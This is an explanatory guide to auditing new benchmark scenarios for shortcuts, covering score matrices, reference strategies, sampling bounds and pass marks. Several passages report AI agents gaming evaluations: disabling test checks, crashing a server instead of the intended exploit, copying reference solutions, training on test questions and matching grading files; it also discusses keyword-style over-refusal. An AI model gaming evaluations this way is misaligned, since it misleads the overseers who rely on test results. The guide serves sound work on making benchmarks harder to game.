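# Checking that new benchmark scenarios are not solved by strategies the benchmark already rewards

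## What the audit checks, and a small example

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) describes it as one or more datasets, together with metrics and a way of combining the results. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to follow progress in the field.

Benchmark maintainers add test cases to cover new situations, or because systems have become too good at the old ones. Each new case takes work to write and money to run, and most of that is wasted if a crude strategy that already does well on the old cases also passes the new one. To catch this before a case is added, an auditor runs a list of known crude strategies on it and compares the results with those on the existing cases.

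### Terms

A *scenario* is one test case with its own setting, task and scoring rule. It can be as small as a single question or as large as a day's work in a simulated office. A *suite* is the set of scenarios whose results evaluators report together. A *candidate scenario* is a proposed scenario that the maintainers have not yet admitted to the suite.

A *strategy* is any fixed way of producing behaviour on scenarios, such as a trained model, a ten-line program or a rule like "always pick answer C". A *shortcut* is a strategy that scores well on the suite without the ability the suite is meant to measure.

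The term "shortcut" comes from machine learning, where *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three give the right answers on more pictures of the same kind, so a high score doesn't show which one the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing because it had learned to go by position.

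Geirhos and colleagues admit that shape was the intended rule only because people expect it to be. An auditor therefore needs a written statement of the intended ability before calling anything a shortcut.

A *score matrix* is a table of scores with a row for each strategy or model and a column for each scenario. In the simplest version, which *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out formally, an entry is 1 if the test taker gets the question right and 0 otherwise. Many benchmarks report only each row's total or average, but the columns also show how strategies differ on each scenario. A scenario makes a *distinction* between two strategies if one scores 1 and the other scores 0, and it makes no distinctions if all the entries in its column are the same.

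### Four problems that people mix up

Redundancy, gaming, contamination and saturation can all make a suite's scores less useful. They have different causes and need different repairs.

*Redundancy* is the degree to which an evaluator can predict a scenario's results from the scenarios already in the suite. It can arise without anyone cheating. Redundancy wastes money, and *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) points out that it also distorts averages by giving too much weight to capabilities that a suite measures many times. However, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a study of how well some benchmark scores predict others, warns that running a predictable benchmark can still show where a model fails or whether it has seen the test data before.

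*Gaming* means raising a benchmark score without raising the ability it measures. Both developers and the system under test can do it. Gevers and colleagues mention Meta's Llama 4 team, which submitted 27 private variants of its model to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the test logs of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found agents that had switched off the checks in a coding test. In at least 4.8% of the logs from one internal security benchmark, an agent succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the particular flaw specified in the task. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, treats a violation of the evaluator's intent as the problem for measurement, whatever the model understood.

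*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data. It often happens by accident when developers collect text from the web. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that share a test item's logic but are worded differently. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. They also trained models on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the other half too, while scores on related benchmarks mostly did not change. The comparison for MuSR was weak because the model scored near chance on the related benchmark before this training. Still, the gain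 on unseen items suggests that a newly written scenario is not necessarily free of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) puts this case, a new item built on an old template, in its own category.

Papers differ on where gaming ends and contamination begins. Hamin and Edelman call it "solution contamination" when an agent looks up the answer online during the test, and Angulo and colleagues also extend the term contamination to cover this. Under the narrower definition above, which covers only training data, the lookup is gaming. The label matters less than the repair. A good way to choose the repair is to ask, as Angulo and colleagues do, whether the trick gave the system information about the answer or changed how the scorer treated a finished answer. In the first case, the evaluator has to isolate the system from the answers and read the transcripts,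 and in the second, fix the scorer so that it stops giving undeserved credit.

*Saturation* occurs when a benchmark loses its power to distinguish between the best systems, whose scores are near the observed ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines it statistically and notes that, if the benchmark was valid, saturation may simply mean that systems can now do the task. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes contamination as a separate problem that speeds up saturation, because easy items are the most likely to appear in training data and any remaining useful signal comes from a few hard items that have not leaked.

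An audit of candidate scenarios addresses redundancy directly and the other three problems less directly. A shortcut that passes every scenario is the easiest way to game a suite, and scores on a suite that one shortcut can pass will reach the ceiling before any model has the ability being tested. But running crude strategies won't show what was in a model's training data.

### Four requests and two candidates

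Suppose a suite measures whether an AI system refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones. It has four scenarios, each a single request. In S1 the user asks for help killing a person, and in S2 the user asks for instructions for making a bomb. Both requests are harmful and contain an obviously dangerous word. In S3 the user asks for a letter that will trick an elderly relative out of her savings, which is harmful but contains no such word. In S4 the user asks for a bread recipe. A system passes S1, S2 and S3 by refusing and passes S4 by helping.

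The example tests four strategies. The first always refuses. The second is a keyword filter, which refuses if the request contains a word from a list ("kill", "bomb", "poison") and complies otherwise. The third always complies. The fourth is a careful reader, which works out what the user is asking for and has the ability the suite is meant to measure.

The maintainers now have two candidates. In Candidate A, the user wants to poison a colleague's coffee. In Candidate B, the user wants to know how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

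| Strategy | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Score | A | Score with A | B | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Keyword filter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Always comply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Careful reader | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

Before any new scenarios are added, two strategies that require no understanding of the scenarios score 0.75, so they are the shortcuts on this suite. "Always comply" is just as crude, but it is not a shortcut here because it scores only 0.25.

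Candidate A has the same column in the matrix as S1 and the already redundant S2, although it looks new to a reader because it mentions an office, a colleague and a method that no other request does. Adding it raises both shortcuts' scores to 0.80 and shrinks the careful reader's lead from 0.25 to 0.20, so the larger suite is slightly worse at separating careful reading from shortcuts. Adding Candidate B, which looks like a minor variation, lowers both shortcuts' scores to 0.60 and widens the lead to 0.40. Candidate B is also the only scenario of the six that puts "always comply" above the keyword filter.

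A scenario can look new to a reader even though an old strategy still solves it. The audit therefore checks whether the strategy's rule gives the right answer for the same reason as before, since the rule may ignore everything the reader found new. An ordinary quality check can easily miss this. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a system for building agent benchmarks automatically, has a separate agent check each new task for structure, reproducibility, verifiability and difficulty before admitting it. These checks are sensible, but they don't include running a known shortcut on the task.

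Something similar happens in full-size benchmarks. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined a benchmark of function calling (getting a model to use software tools correctly) with 20 listed categories. When they grouped the categories by which models did well on them, they found only seven groups, one of which included three categories testing the same simple skill in Python, Java and JavaScript. In MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 14 subjects from biology to economics, the average correlation between subjects was 0.95. They also found that 100 programming tasks from a single code library separated models in nearly as many ways as 100 tasks from seven libraries, so the variety of topics added very little. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses a compatible rule for agent benchmarks, judging coverage by whether correct solutions need structurally different sequences of tools.

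These correlations show redundancy for a particular population of models, but not that the models are using a shortcut. Models could rank the same way in physics and mathematics because of real ability in both. To test for shortcuts, the auditor has to add the shortcuts themselves to the matrix as rows.

The keyword filter is worth including because trained models can behave rather like one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts written in the vocabulary of unsafe ones, and Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them. Llama 2 is long out of date, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports refusal rates on the same prompts of 4.22% for Llama-3-8B and 0.44% for Qwen-2.5-7B, though it still concludes that surface words can trigger a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows that a model can pick up a keyword filter from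 its training examples. The researchers produced the effect deliberately by taking 256 harmful queries with training responses and adding a refusal statement only to the responses to the 51 or so queries that contained a chosen keyword. The trained models then complied less often with harmless queries containing that keyword, while their behaviour on other queries hardly changed.

Candidate B belongs to a type that *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) calls "lexically unsafe but semantically safe". The table shows that a strategy of always complying passes such prompts. To address this weakness, Röttger and colleagues added 200 unsafe prompts to their safe ones, most of them made by changing a few words, such as "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

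### Two conditions for admission

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, hold that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the target capability. Split in two and cut down to what an auditor can actually run, that gives the conditions for admitting a candidate:

- Known shortcuts fail it.
- A system with the intended ability passes it.

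Candidate A breaks the rule about shortcuts. So did many of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the time. The rule covers only known shortcuts because nobody can run every strategy that lacks the ability being tested. Shortcuts here are the strategies that score well on the existing suite. The rule can't require every crude strategy to fail, because when the only options are to refuse or to help, either always refuse or always comply will pass any given scenario, and no scenario would be admitted. Candidate B meets the rule even though always comply passes the scenario, because S1, S2 and S3 keep that strategy's score on the suite low.

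A shortcut counts against a scenario even if no current model uses it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score supports a claim about capability only if success requires that capability. Its audit examines finished runs, and it reasonably clears a run in which the agent never used an answer file left within reach. A maintainer deciding on a scenario needs a stricter standard, because the next model may open the file. Similarly, Angulo and colleagues don't count a prompt telling a model not to look for the answers as a safeguard, because the test would then depend on the obedience of the model being tested.

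The audit must also check that a capable system passes, which is easier to forget. Suppose Candidate C has a broken scoring rule that fails every response. The two shortcuts drop to 0.60, as they did with Candidate B, so an auditor who looked only at those two rows would admit Candidate C. The fault shows in the careful reader's score, which falls from 1.00 to 0.80. For real tasks, Zhu and colleagues recommend an oracle solver, a program that proves a task is possible by completing it correctly. They also suggest closely examining any easy task that agents keep failing.

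The audit also needs a separate check for redundancy, because a candidate can meet both conditions and still add little. A second scenario like B, about killing some other kind of program, would bring all three crude strategies to 0.50. A third would raise "always comply" to 0.57, the highest of the three, so the suite would reward a different shortcut than before.

The auditor first writes down the ability that the suite should measure, then lists the strategies to test against and runs them on the existing suite to see which ones score well. Next, the auditor runs them all on the candidate scenario, confirms that the shortcuts fail and a capable system passes, and compares the candidate's column with the columns already in the matrix. The auditor then admits the scenario, rewrites it or drops it, and rescores the whole suite after each admission.

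## Choosing the strategies a new scenario must defeat

An auditor runs every candidate scenario against the same list of *reference strategies*. The four-request example needed only three crude strategies, which were easy to think of because a system could only refuse or help. An agent that books flights or writes programs has far more ways to score without the intended ability, so the auditor has to search for them more methodically. It makes sense to start with the simplest, because if a five-line program passes a candidate, the maintainers can send it back for rewriting before anyone runs a longer test.

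Strategies that score badly on the existing suite also stay on the list, because new scenarios can make one of them a shortcut, as happened with "always comply".

| Kind of strategy | What its success can reveal | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, constant and do-nothing behaviour | Credit for no work or for one fixed reply | A few lines of code | Flaws that a system can exploit only after reading the task |
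| Partial input | Answers that don't depend on the evidence | A run of an existing model, or some training | Shortcuts that use the whole input |
| Simple rules tuned on the suite | Surface patterns that scenarios share | Some hours of a person's time | Patterns that are hard to put into words |
| Recall of published items | Close copies of public tests | A search of public data | Reworded copies and private data |
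| Brute-force search | A small number of possible answers | Computing time, which grows with the number of answers | Tasks that give no way to check a guess |
| Past winning entries | Methods that already work on the suite | Making old code run on a new scenario | Methods that nobody has entered |
| Specialists trained on one scenario | High scores from narrow training | Hours on expensive chips for each scenario | Anything that needed a longer training run |

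### Doing nothing, giving one answer and guessing

The do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because in those tasks the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and decline, and the scorer passes it if the airline's database is unchanged. As Zhu and colleagues point out, an agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged. Such requests make up 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which tried to help the customers, passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

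The opposite strategy, printing the entire database, does slightly better. It passes the impossible requests plus another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, where the scorer only checks whether the reply contains a certain piece of text from the database. In total, it passes 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks.

A do-nothing agent costs almost nothing to run. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many models on the same agent benchmarks, spent $180.49 testing Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 airline tasks. Opus 4.1 passed 54% of them, but at least seven of the 14 models tested scored below the do-nothing agent's 38%, including GPT-5 (30%) and DeepSeek R1 (10%). These models date from 2025, and the project used its own *harness* (the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools and memory), so the comparison is rough. GPT-5's lower score also doesn't mean it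 was worse at customer service than the do-nothing agent, because a model that handled half of the possible requests correctly and wrongly granted all the impossible ones would score 31%. Scoring possible and impossible requests separately would show which kind a model gets wrong.

A constant strategy gives the same answer every time. WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks for agents, includes some questions that have no answer, and Zhu and colleagues found that its language-model judge accepts an empty reply to them. A constant answer can also pass a test whose inputs are too similar. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. A program that always outputs zero passes a test of ReLU that uses only negative numbers.

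For safety tests, the auditor needs both constant strategies, always refusing and always complying. Each one's score depends on the mix of scenarios. On a test with nine harmful requests for every harmless one, always refusing scores 90%. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for one of its older models, avoids this problem by separately reporting the share of replies that contain nothing unsafe and the share of harmless requests, taken from XSTest, that the model complies with. Always refusing scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

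Random guessing matters most when the answer is one of a few options. GPQA, a graduate-level science test, offers four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and one of them scored 8.5% on GPQA. Such models often fail to answer in the required format. If a model's score rises from 8.5% to 25% after training, it may only have learned to print one of the four letters. An auditor who compared it only with the untrained model would mistake this for progress in science.

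### Ignoring part of the task

Partial-input strategies work on many multiple-choice tests because test writers invent wrong options to go with a real answer, which then stands out. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post by the researcher shash42, describes a simple trained classifier that picks answers from the options alone. The post also reports that at least half of MMMU Pro, a test about images, can be answered without the images.

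An auditor can delete the picture, the document or the question and run an existing model on what remains, which requires no training. In a game, the equivalent is a program that acts on the clock alone and ignores the other players. If the model passes, it may already know the answer. In that case, the scenario is still a poor test of reading the document, but better wrong options won't fix it. The writer has to ask about something the model can only learn from the document.

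### Rules, recall, search and training

The keyword filter is a simple rule tuned on the suite. To make a rule like this, the auditor reads the existing scenarios, writes a first version, checks which scenarios it gets wrong and adjusts it until the score stops rising. The auditor has to finish tuning before looking at the candidate scenario. Otherwise the rule may pass only because the auditor wrote the answer into it.

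A recall strategy looks up the published item closest to the candidate and returns its stored answer. This catches a candidate that somebody adapted from a public test, perhaps without realising it, but misses reworded copies, such as the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data. AI agents use published items when they can. In one of Rank and colleagues' tests, an agent running MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions as training data and repeated them ten times so that the model it was training would memorise them.

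Brute-force search, which did well on the early ARC-AGI puzzles, generates many possible answers and keeps one that fits the examples in the task. If a suite has had a public competition, the auditor can also run the winning entries, since their methods already work on it. The auditor should run them unchanged at first, because an entry that needs heavy rewriting for the candidate scenario is no longer the same strategy.

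The most expensive entries on the list are specialists, which are models trained for a single task. In an example from Rank and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, for function calling alone. The resulting model scored 89% on a function-calling test called BFCL, while Google's own general-purpose version scored 67%. The agent had at most ten hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training. That much chip time costs up to about $30, and running the agent costs extra. Rank and colleagues caution that a model trained this way is less general than Google's.

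If a specialist trained on an old scenario passes the candidate, the candidate probably requires little that is new. The auditor learns less from a failure, because a longer training run might have succeeded. For scenarios with several agents, the auditor can train the specialist as an opponent that exploits the others. The list should also include attacks on the scorer. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found such attacks by having a coding agent examine ten popular benchmarks.

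### Keeping the list short enough to run

The list of strategies can grow quickly. Ten keyword filters with slightly different word lists take ten times as long to run as one, and the auditor may learn nothing more from them. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, where they wanted a small set of wrong programming-contest solutions for judging how well automatically written tests catch mistakes. For each of 554,056 wrong programs, they recorded which official tests it failed, writing 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass.

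Suppose three programs have the rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The third row is the sum of the other two, so the programs contain only two independent patterns of failure. This number is the *rank* of the matrix. Any two of the rows would cover both patterns, and Luo and colleagues prefer the pair that overlaps least. They measure overlap by dividing the number of tests that both programs fail by the number that at least one of them fails. This gives 1/2 for (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and 0 for (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), so they would keep the second pair. Finding the best set takes too long on a large matrix, so they start from a random set and swap rows in and out as long as the average overlap falls, then repeat from other random starts. They kept fewer than 2% of the original programs.

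Luo and colleagues also threw out programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, because almost any test catches them, which inflates the scores. But an auditor should keep the do-nothing agent on the list even if it usually fails, since it takes almost no compute to run and the maintainers will want to know about any scenario it passes.

Two strategies with the same row may also get different results on a new scenario. Suppose a second keyword filter lists "kill" and "bomb" but not "poison". It gets the same results as the original filter on S1 to S4. On Candidate A, the request to poison a colleague's coffee, the original filter refuses and passes, while the shorter one complies and fails. An auditor who had kept only the shorter filter would wrongly conclude that Candidate A defeats keyword filters. Before dropping one of two strategies with matching rows, the auditor should read their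 rules and, if in doubt, keep the more thorough one.

### Finding strategies that nobody has listed

So far, the list contains only kinds of strategy people have seen before. To find others, shash42 recommends that developers imagine training a model on tasks like theirs until it scores 90%, and ask what that model would still be unable to do. They can ask people who improve models for a living, or a coding agent. shash42 asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for shortcuts in the data for a new evaluation, and the result led the team to rethink how they were building it. Training a small model on the scenarios and reading its output also revealed shortcuts that shash42 had not expected.

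The other place to look for strategies is in the logs of runs that scored well. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting with odd results, such as agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks. While revising CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications, they noticed that agents kept succeeding at one type of attack, which requires making an application contact a forbidden server. The agents could contact the server themselves. After the team blocked direct contact, success rates fell by 10%.

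Fixing one flaw in a benchmark is often not enough. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, describes a coding benchmark whose task files still contained their version history. Poolside's agent copied the reference solutions from that history. After removing it, Poolside kept checking and found several more forms of cheating.

Rank and colleagues had a language model check the code and data from each run, and it flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Twelve were in the 84 runs of Claude Opus 4.6, which also had the highest overall score. Some of the methods were new enough to deserve separate entries in a list of reference strategies. For example, an agent running Kimi K2.5 read the grading files for HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and wrote training data to match their themes and marking criteria.

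Reading many logs can also show how few strategies agents use. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied 1,338 runs from the same benchmark. They labelled the training methods with scripts and a language model, then reviewed the labels themselves. In 89.5% of cases, agents in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, started with a low-compute method that adjusts only a small part of the model. Agents in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, started by adjusting the whole model in 71.9% of cases. Most agents then kept their first strategy, and only 74 of 3,557 moves from one training attempt to the next (2.1%) involved a change of strategy.

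This is also the weakness of logs, since they contain only what the agents tried. Lim and colleagues interrupted some runs, told the agent to switch to another strategy, and compared the result with letting it continue on its own from the same point. Switching did better on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points. They trained only one small model, so the gain may differ for other models. Still, an auditor who only reads logs may miss the best strategy for a benchmark, even with a thousand logs.

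### PostTrainBench and copying from stronger models

PostTrainBench, the benchmark behind these logs, measures how well AI agents can do *post-training*, the stage after a language model has learned from general text, when developers teach it to follow instructions and perform particular tasks. The agent gets a small model that has not been through this stage, a target test, internet access and up to ten hours on one H100 GPU. A full evaluation pairs each of four small models with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations. The tests cover mathematics, science, programming, function calling, medical advice and creative writing. Agents may not train on the test data or hand in a different model, but are otherwise free to choose their method. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, interprets the overall score as reflecting "broad post-training competence" in its summary, *PostTrainBench*.

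A much simpler strategy, showing the untrained models a few worked examples before each question, gets quite far on these tests. In the original paper, it raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 18.1%, compared with 23.2% for Opus 4.6 and 51.1% for the versions trained by the models' own developers. It matched or beat Opus 4.6 on four of the seven tests and lost badly only on function calling, with 1.7% against 75.9%. Agents can't submit this strategy because the benchmark fixes the prompts. But a lot of early progress evidently requires little more than the right answer format, so Rank and colleagues expect scores up to about 30% to be relatively easy.

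shash42 argues that the most promising way to score higher is *distillation*, here meaning training the small model on reasoning written by a stronger one. Learning by trial and error is hard to fit into ten hours on one chip, especially for the writing and medical tests, where a second model would have to grade every attempt. Much of the score would then depend on whether the agent finds a recent strong model whose reasoning it can copy. According to shash42, the two best models on the benchmark at the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model GLM-5.2, did this in most of their runs.

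*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) gives a lower count for GLM-5.2. The paper tested four existing models on all 28 combinations and counted the runs in which the agent used a larger model as a teacher.

| Model | Runs with a larger teacher (of 28) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 26.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 27.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 29.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 | 36.36 |

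The two counts may measure different things. An agent that downloads a public dataset of a stronger model's reasoning fits shash42's description, but the researchers may not have counted it as using a teacher. The researchers also used a less powerful chip than the official benchmark does and supplied many datasets in advance.

The models that used a teacher more often scored higher, but four models are too few to show that using a teacher was the cause. The researchers' own model scored 29.95%, about the same as GLM-5.2, although its training data had no examples of using a teacher. It was weaker on the creative-writing test, where the researchers say large gains often rely on a teacher. Six of DeepSeek's ten runs with a teacher were on the writing and medical tests, and Claude Fable 5 used distillation only on those two. Copying from stronger models is therefore an important way to score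 well on these two tests, but the evidence that it dominates the whole benchmark is mostly shash42's reading of the logs.

An unexpected ranking can be a reason to read the logs. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi noticed that GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on PostTrainBench while Fable and GPT-5.5 did poorly, and could not explain why. One possible explanation is that these models differ in how often they copy from a teacher.

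### When a strategy is a shortcut and when it is a skill

shash42 calls distillation a shortcut because PostTrainBench is supposed to track progress towards AI that improves itself. Whoever trains the strongest model in existence has no stronger model to copy from. An agent could therefore become very good at finding and copying teachers without getting any closer to improving a model at the frontier. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* makes a milder criticism, that the rules allow distillation but that it may let a model raise its score through "a relatively simple strategy".

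On the other hand, distillation is normal engineering practice. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widespread in post-training this year's leading models. It also cites the technical report on Gemma 3, in which Google reports that post-training relied on distillation from a larger model. PostTrainBench compares its agents with Google's official Gemma-3-4B, so a ban on distillation would hold the agents to a stricter rule than Google's engineers followed. Rank and colleagues don't treat distillation as cheating either. They list distillation from more capable models among the methods that agents will probably need to match the official versions, and they designed the benchmark to capture such gains.

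The parties to this dispute agree that distillation works but disagree about what ability the benchmark should measure. An auditor can make that disagreement more concrete by testing whether the strategy still works on tasks outside the suite that need the same ability. The keyword filter fails this test because it mistakes a question about how to kill a Python process for a harmful request.

For PostTrainBench, the choice of outside tasks depends on the written statement of the ability. If the ability is making a small model useful with whatever is available, the outside tasks involve other small models and other tests. Distillation should work there too, so it counts as a skill. If the ability is improving the best model in existence, distillation is impossible on the outside tasks because there is no stronger model to learn from. To measure this second ability, maintainers could rerun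 the benchmark without access to stronger models or their output and see how far each agent's score falls.

The test can also examine the models that the agents produce. *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* claims that distilled models do better on benchmarks and common tasks than on unusual ones. This is a commentator's opinion with no measurement behind it. But if the agent's job is to produce a generally useful model, a good score on the target test is not enough. The Gemma model with 89% on BFCL, for example, should also have to handle kinds of function calls that BFCL doesn't contain.

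A strategy may fail on outside tasks only because they are harder, so the auditor has to check that a capable system can still do them. The outside tasks may also share the suite's flaw. If every new harmful request happened to contain the word "bomb", the keyword filter would pass and be mistaken for a skill. It helps if the person who writes the tasks has not worked on the suite and doesn't know which strategy is under suspicion.

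Some strategies will keep only part of their score outside the suite. The auditor should keep each of these as its own row in the matrix and record its scores inside and outside the suite. The maintainers should then state in the suite's rules whether systems may use the strategy, so that readers know what a high score includes.

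## Running the strategies and setting a pass mark

Before testing a candidate scenario, the auditor writes down how many attempts each reference strategy will get, what counts as a pass, and how often a shortcut may pass before the candidate fails the audit. The auditor then runs every strategy, starting with those that take the fewest resources. At least one *positive control*, a person or purpose-built program that does the task in the intended way, also attempts the scenario.

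| Shortcuts | Positive control | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | Passes | The scenario requires something the shortcuts lack | Admit, if it is not redundant |
| At least one passes | Passes | The task doesn't need the ability, or the scorer is too generous | Repair |
| All fail | Fails | The scenario is broken, unclear or extremely hard | Find the cause, then repair or reject |
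| At least one passes | Fails | The scorer rewards the wrong thing | Repair the scorer or reject |

A strategy that is not a shortcut on the existing suite may pass, as "always comply" did on Candidate B.

Some systems that generate tasks automatically apply part of this procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on training agents to use computers, sets three conditions for a task's scorer, *e*:

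e(s₀) = 0, e(s⁺) = 1, e(sₖ⁻) < 1 for every k

Here s₀ is the state of the computer before the agent starts, s⁺ is a successful end state, and each sₖ⁻ is a wrong end state. A scorer that gives the do-nothing agent any credit breaks the condition on s₀. But these conditions test only the scorer, so an auditor still has to look for strategies that reach s⁺ without the intended ability.

When a shortcut passes, the fault may be in the task or in the scorer. Zhu and colleagues call the first a failure of *task validity* and the second a failure of *outcome validity*. Scorer faults are common. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from real changes to the software that runs AI models. In one review of 54 candidates, 27 needed changes to the checking code, including 22 that needed changes to the scoring tests.

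A repaired candidate must repeat the whole procedure, because a change that blocks a shortcut may also block an honest solution. Repairs need a limit, since each retest is another chance to pass by luck. *Beyond Task Completion* discards a candidate that still fails after two rounds. For scenarios already in the suite, Shao and colleagues call for a new audit whenever the task files, scorer, harness or scoring rule change.

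### How many attempts to run

The keyword filter always gives the same answer to the same request, so one attempt is enough. Strategies that involve chance and scenarios whose details vary between runs need more than one. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to program the rules of video games. An agent running Qwen-3.8-Max solved 45% of the tasks per attempt on average, but over three attempts it solved 63% at least once and only 28% every time.

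A strategy that fails in all n independent attempts may still have a true success rate, p, above zero. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30.

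ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small puzzle games, sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on how often random play may win a level. Confirming by sampling that a level meets this limit takes about 30,000 attempts with no successes. A million random steps would be only 10,000 attempts if each lasted 100 steps (an assumed figure). Even with no successes, the upper bound on the win rate would then be about 3 in 10,000. An auditor who wants to allow for one success needs about 47,000 attempts, because the upper bound after one success in n attempts is about 4.74/n.

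The bound holds only if the auditor fixes the number of attempts in advance. Suppose a strategy's true success rate is 5% and the auditor plans 60 attempts, enough for a bound of 5%. The strategy has a 4.6% chance of failing all 60, which would make its success rate look lower than it is. If the auditor starts a new batch of 60 whenever a batch contains a success, the chance of getting a batch with no successes within three tries is 13%. The attempts must also be independent, so running a program 60 times with the same random seed counts as one attempt.

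The bound applies only to the strategy the auditor ran. Thirty thousand failures by a random player don't show that a player following one simple rule would fail.

### Calculating the rate exactly

For some scenarios, the auditor can calculate the success rate without running anything. Suppose a game has four buttons, the player must press the right one six times in a row, and one wrong press ends the attempt. A random player wins with probability (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096, which is over the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the game requires seven correct presses, the probability falls to 1 in 16,384, which is within the limit.

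An auditor who relied on sampling would usually fail to certify the seven-press game, even though its true win rate under random play is below the limit. A random player has an 84% chance of winning at least once in 30,000 attempts, and one win is enough to prevent certification. Sampling works well only when the true rate is far below the limit.

In a more complicated game, the auditor lists every possible state. A winning state has a value of 1, and a losing state or a timeout has a value of 0. For a random player, any other state's value is the average value of the states that its available actions lead to. Solving these equations together gives the probability of winning from the start. The ARC Prize Foundation builds a similar map of states and reports that random play wins one introductory level exactly 1 time in 355.

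This method requires a manageable number of states and a strategy whose choices the auditor can write down as probabilities, which rules out most uses of a language model. Each state must include everything that affects what happens next, such as hidden counters and the number of steps left. If the map is too large to finish, the auditor can count unexplored states as losses to get a lower bound on the win rate, and as wins to get an upper bound.

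### Partial credit and chance

Partial credit can reward a strategy for changing nothing. Williams and colleagues test both the new behaviour an agent must add and the existing behaviour it must not break. An unchanged program passes all the tests of existing behaviour. With the median numbers of tests, seven for new behaviour and ten for existing behaviour, an agent that does nothing would get 59% if it were scored on the share of tests passed. They avoid this by requiring every test to pass.

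However, all-or-nothing scoring loses information about near misses. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on science experiments with a robot arm in a simulated laboratory, and reported both a strict success rate and a milestone score out of 100. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at no tasks but got a milestone score of 16.3. If a benchmark publishes both kinds of score, the auditor should set a pass mark for each, because a shortcut that never completes the task may still earn partial credit.

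Raw scores are also hard to compare when guessing is easier on some scenarios than on others. A common correction is:

(strategy's score − chance score) / (positive control's score − chance score)

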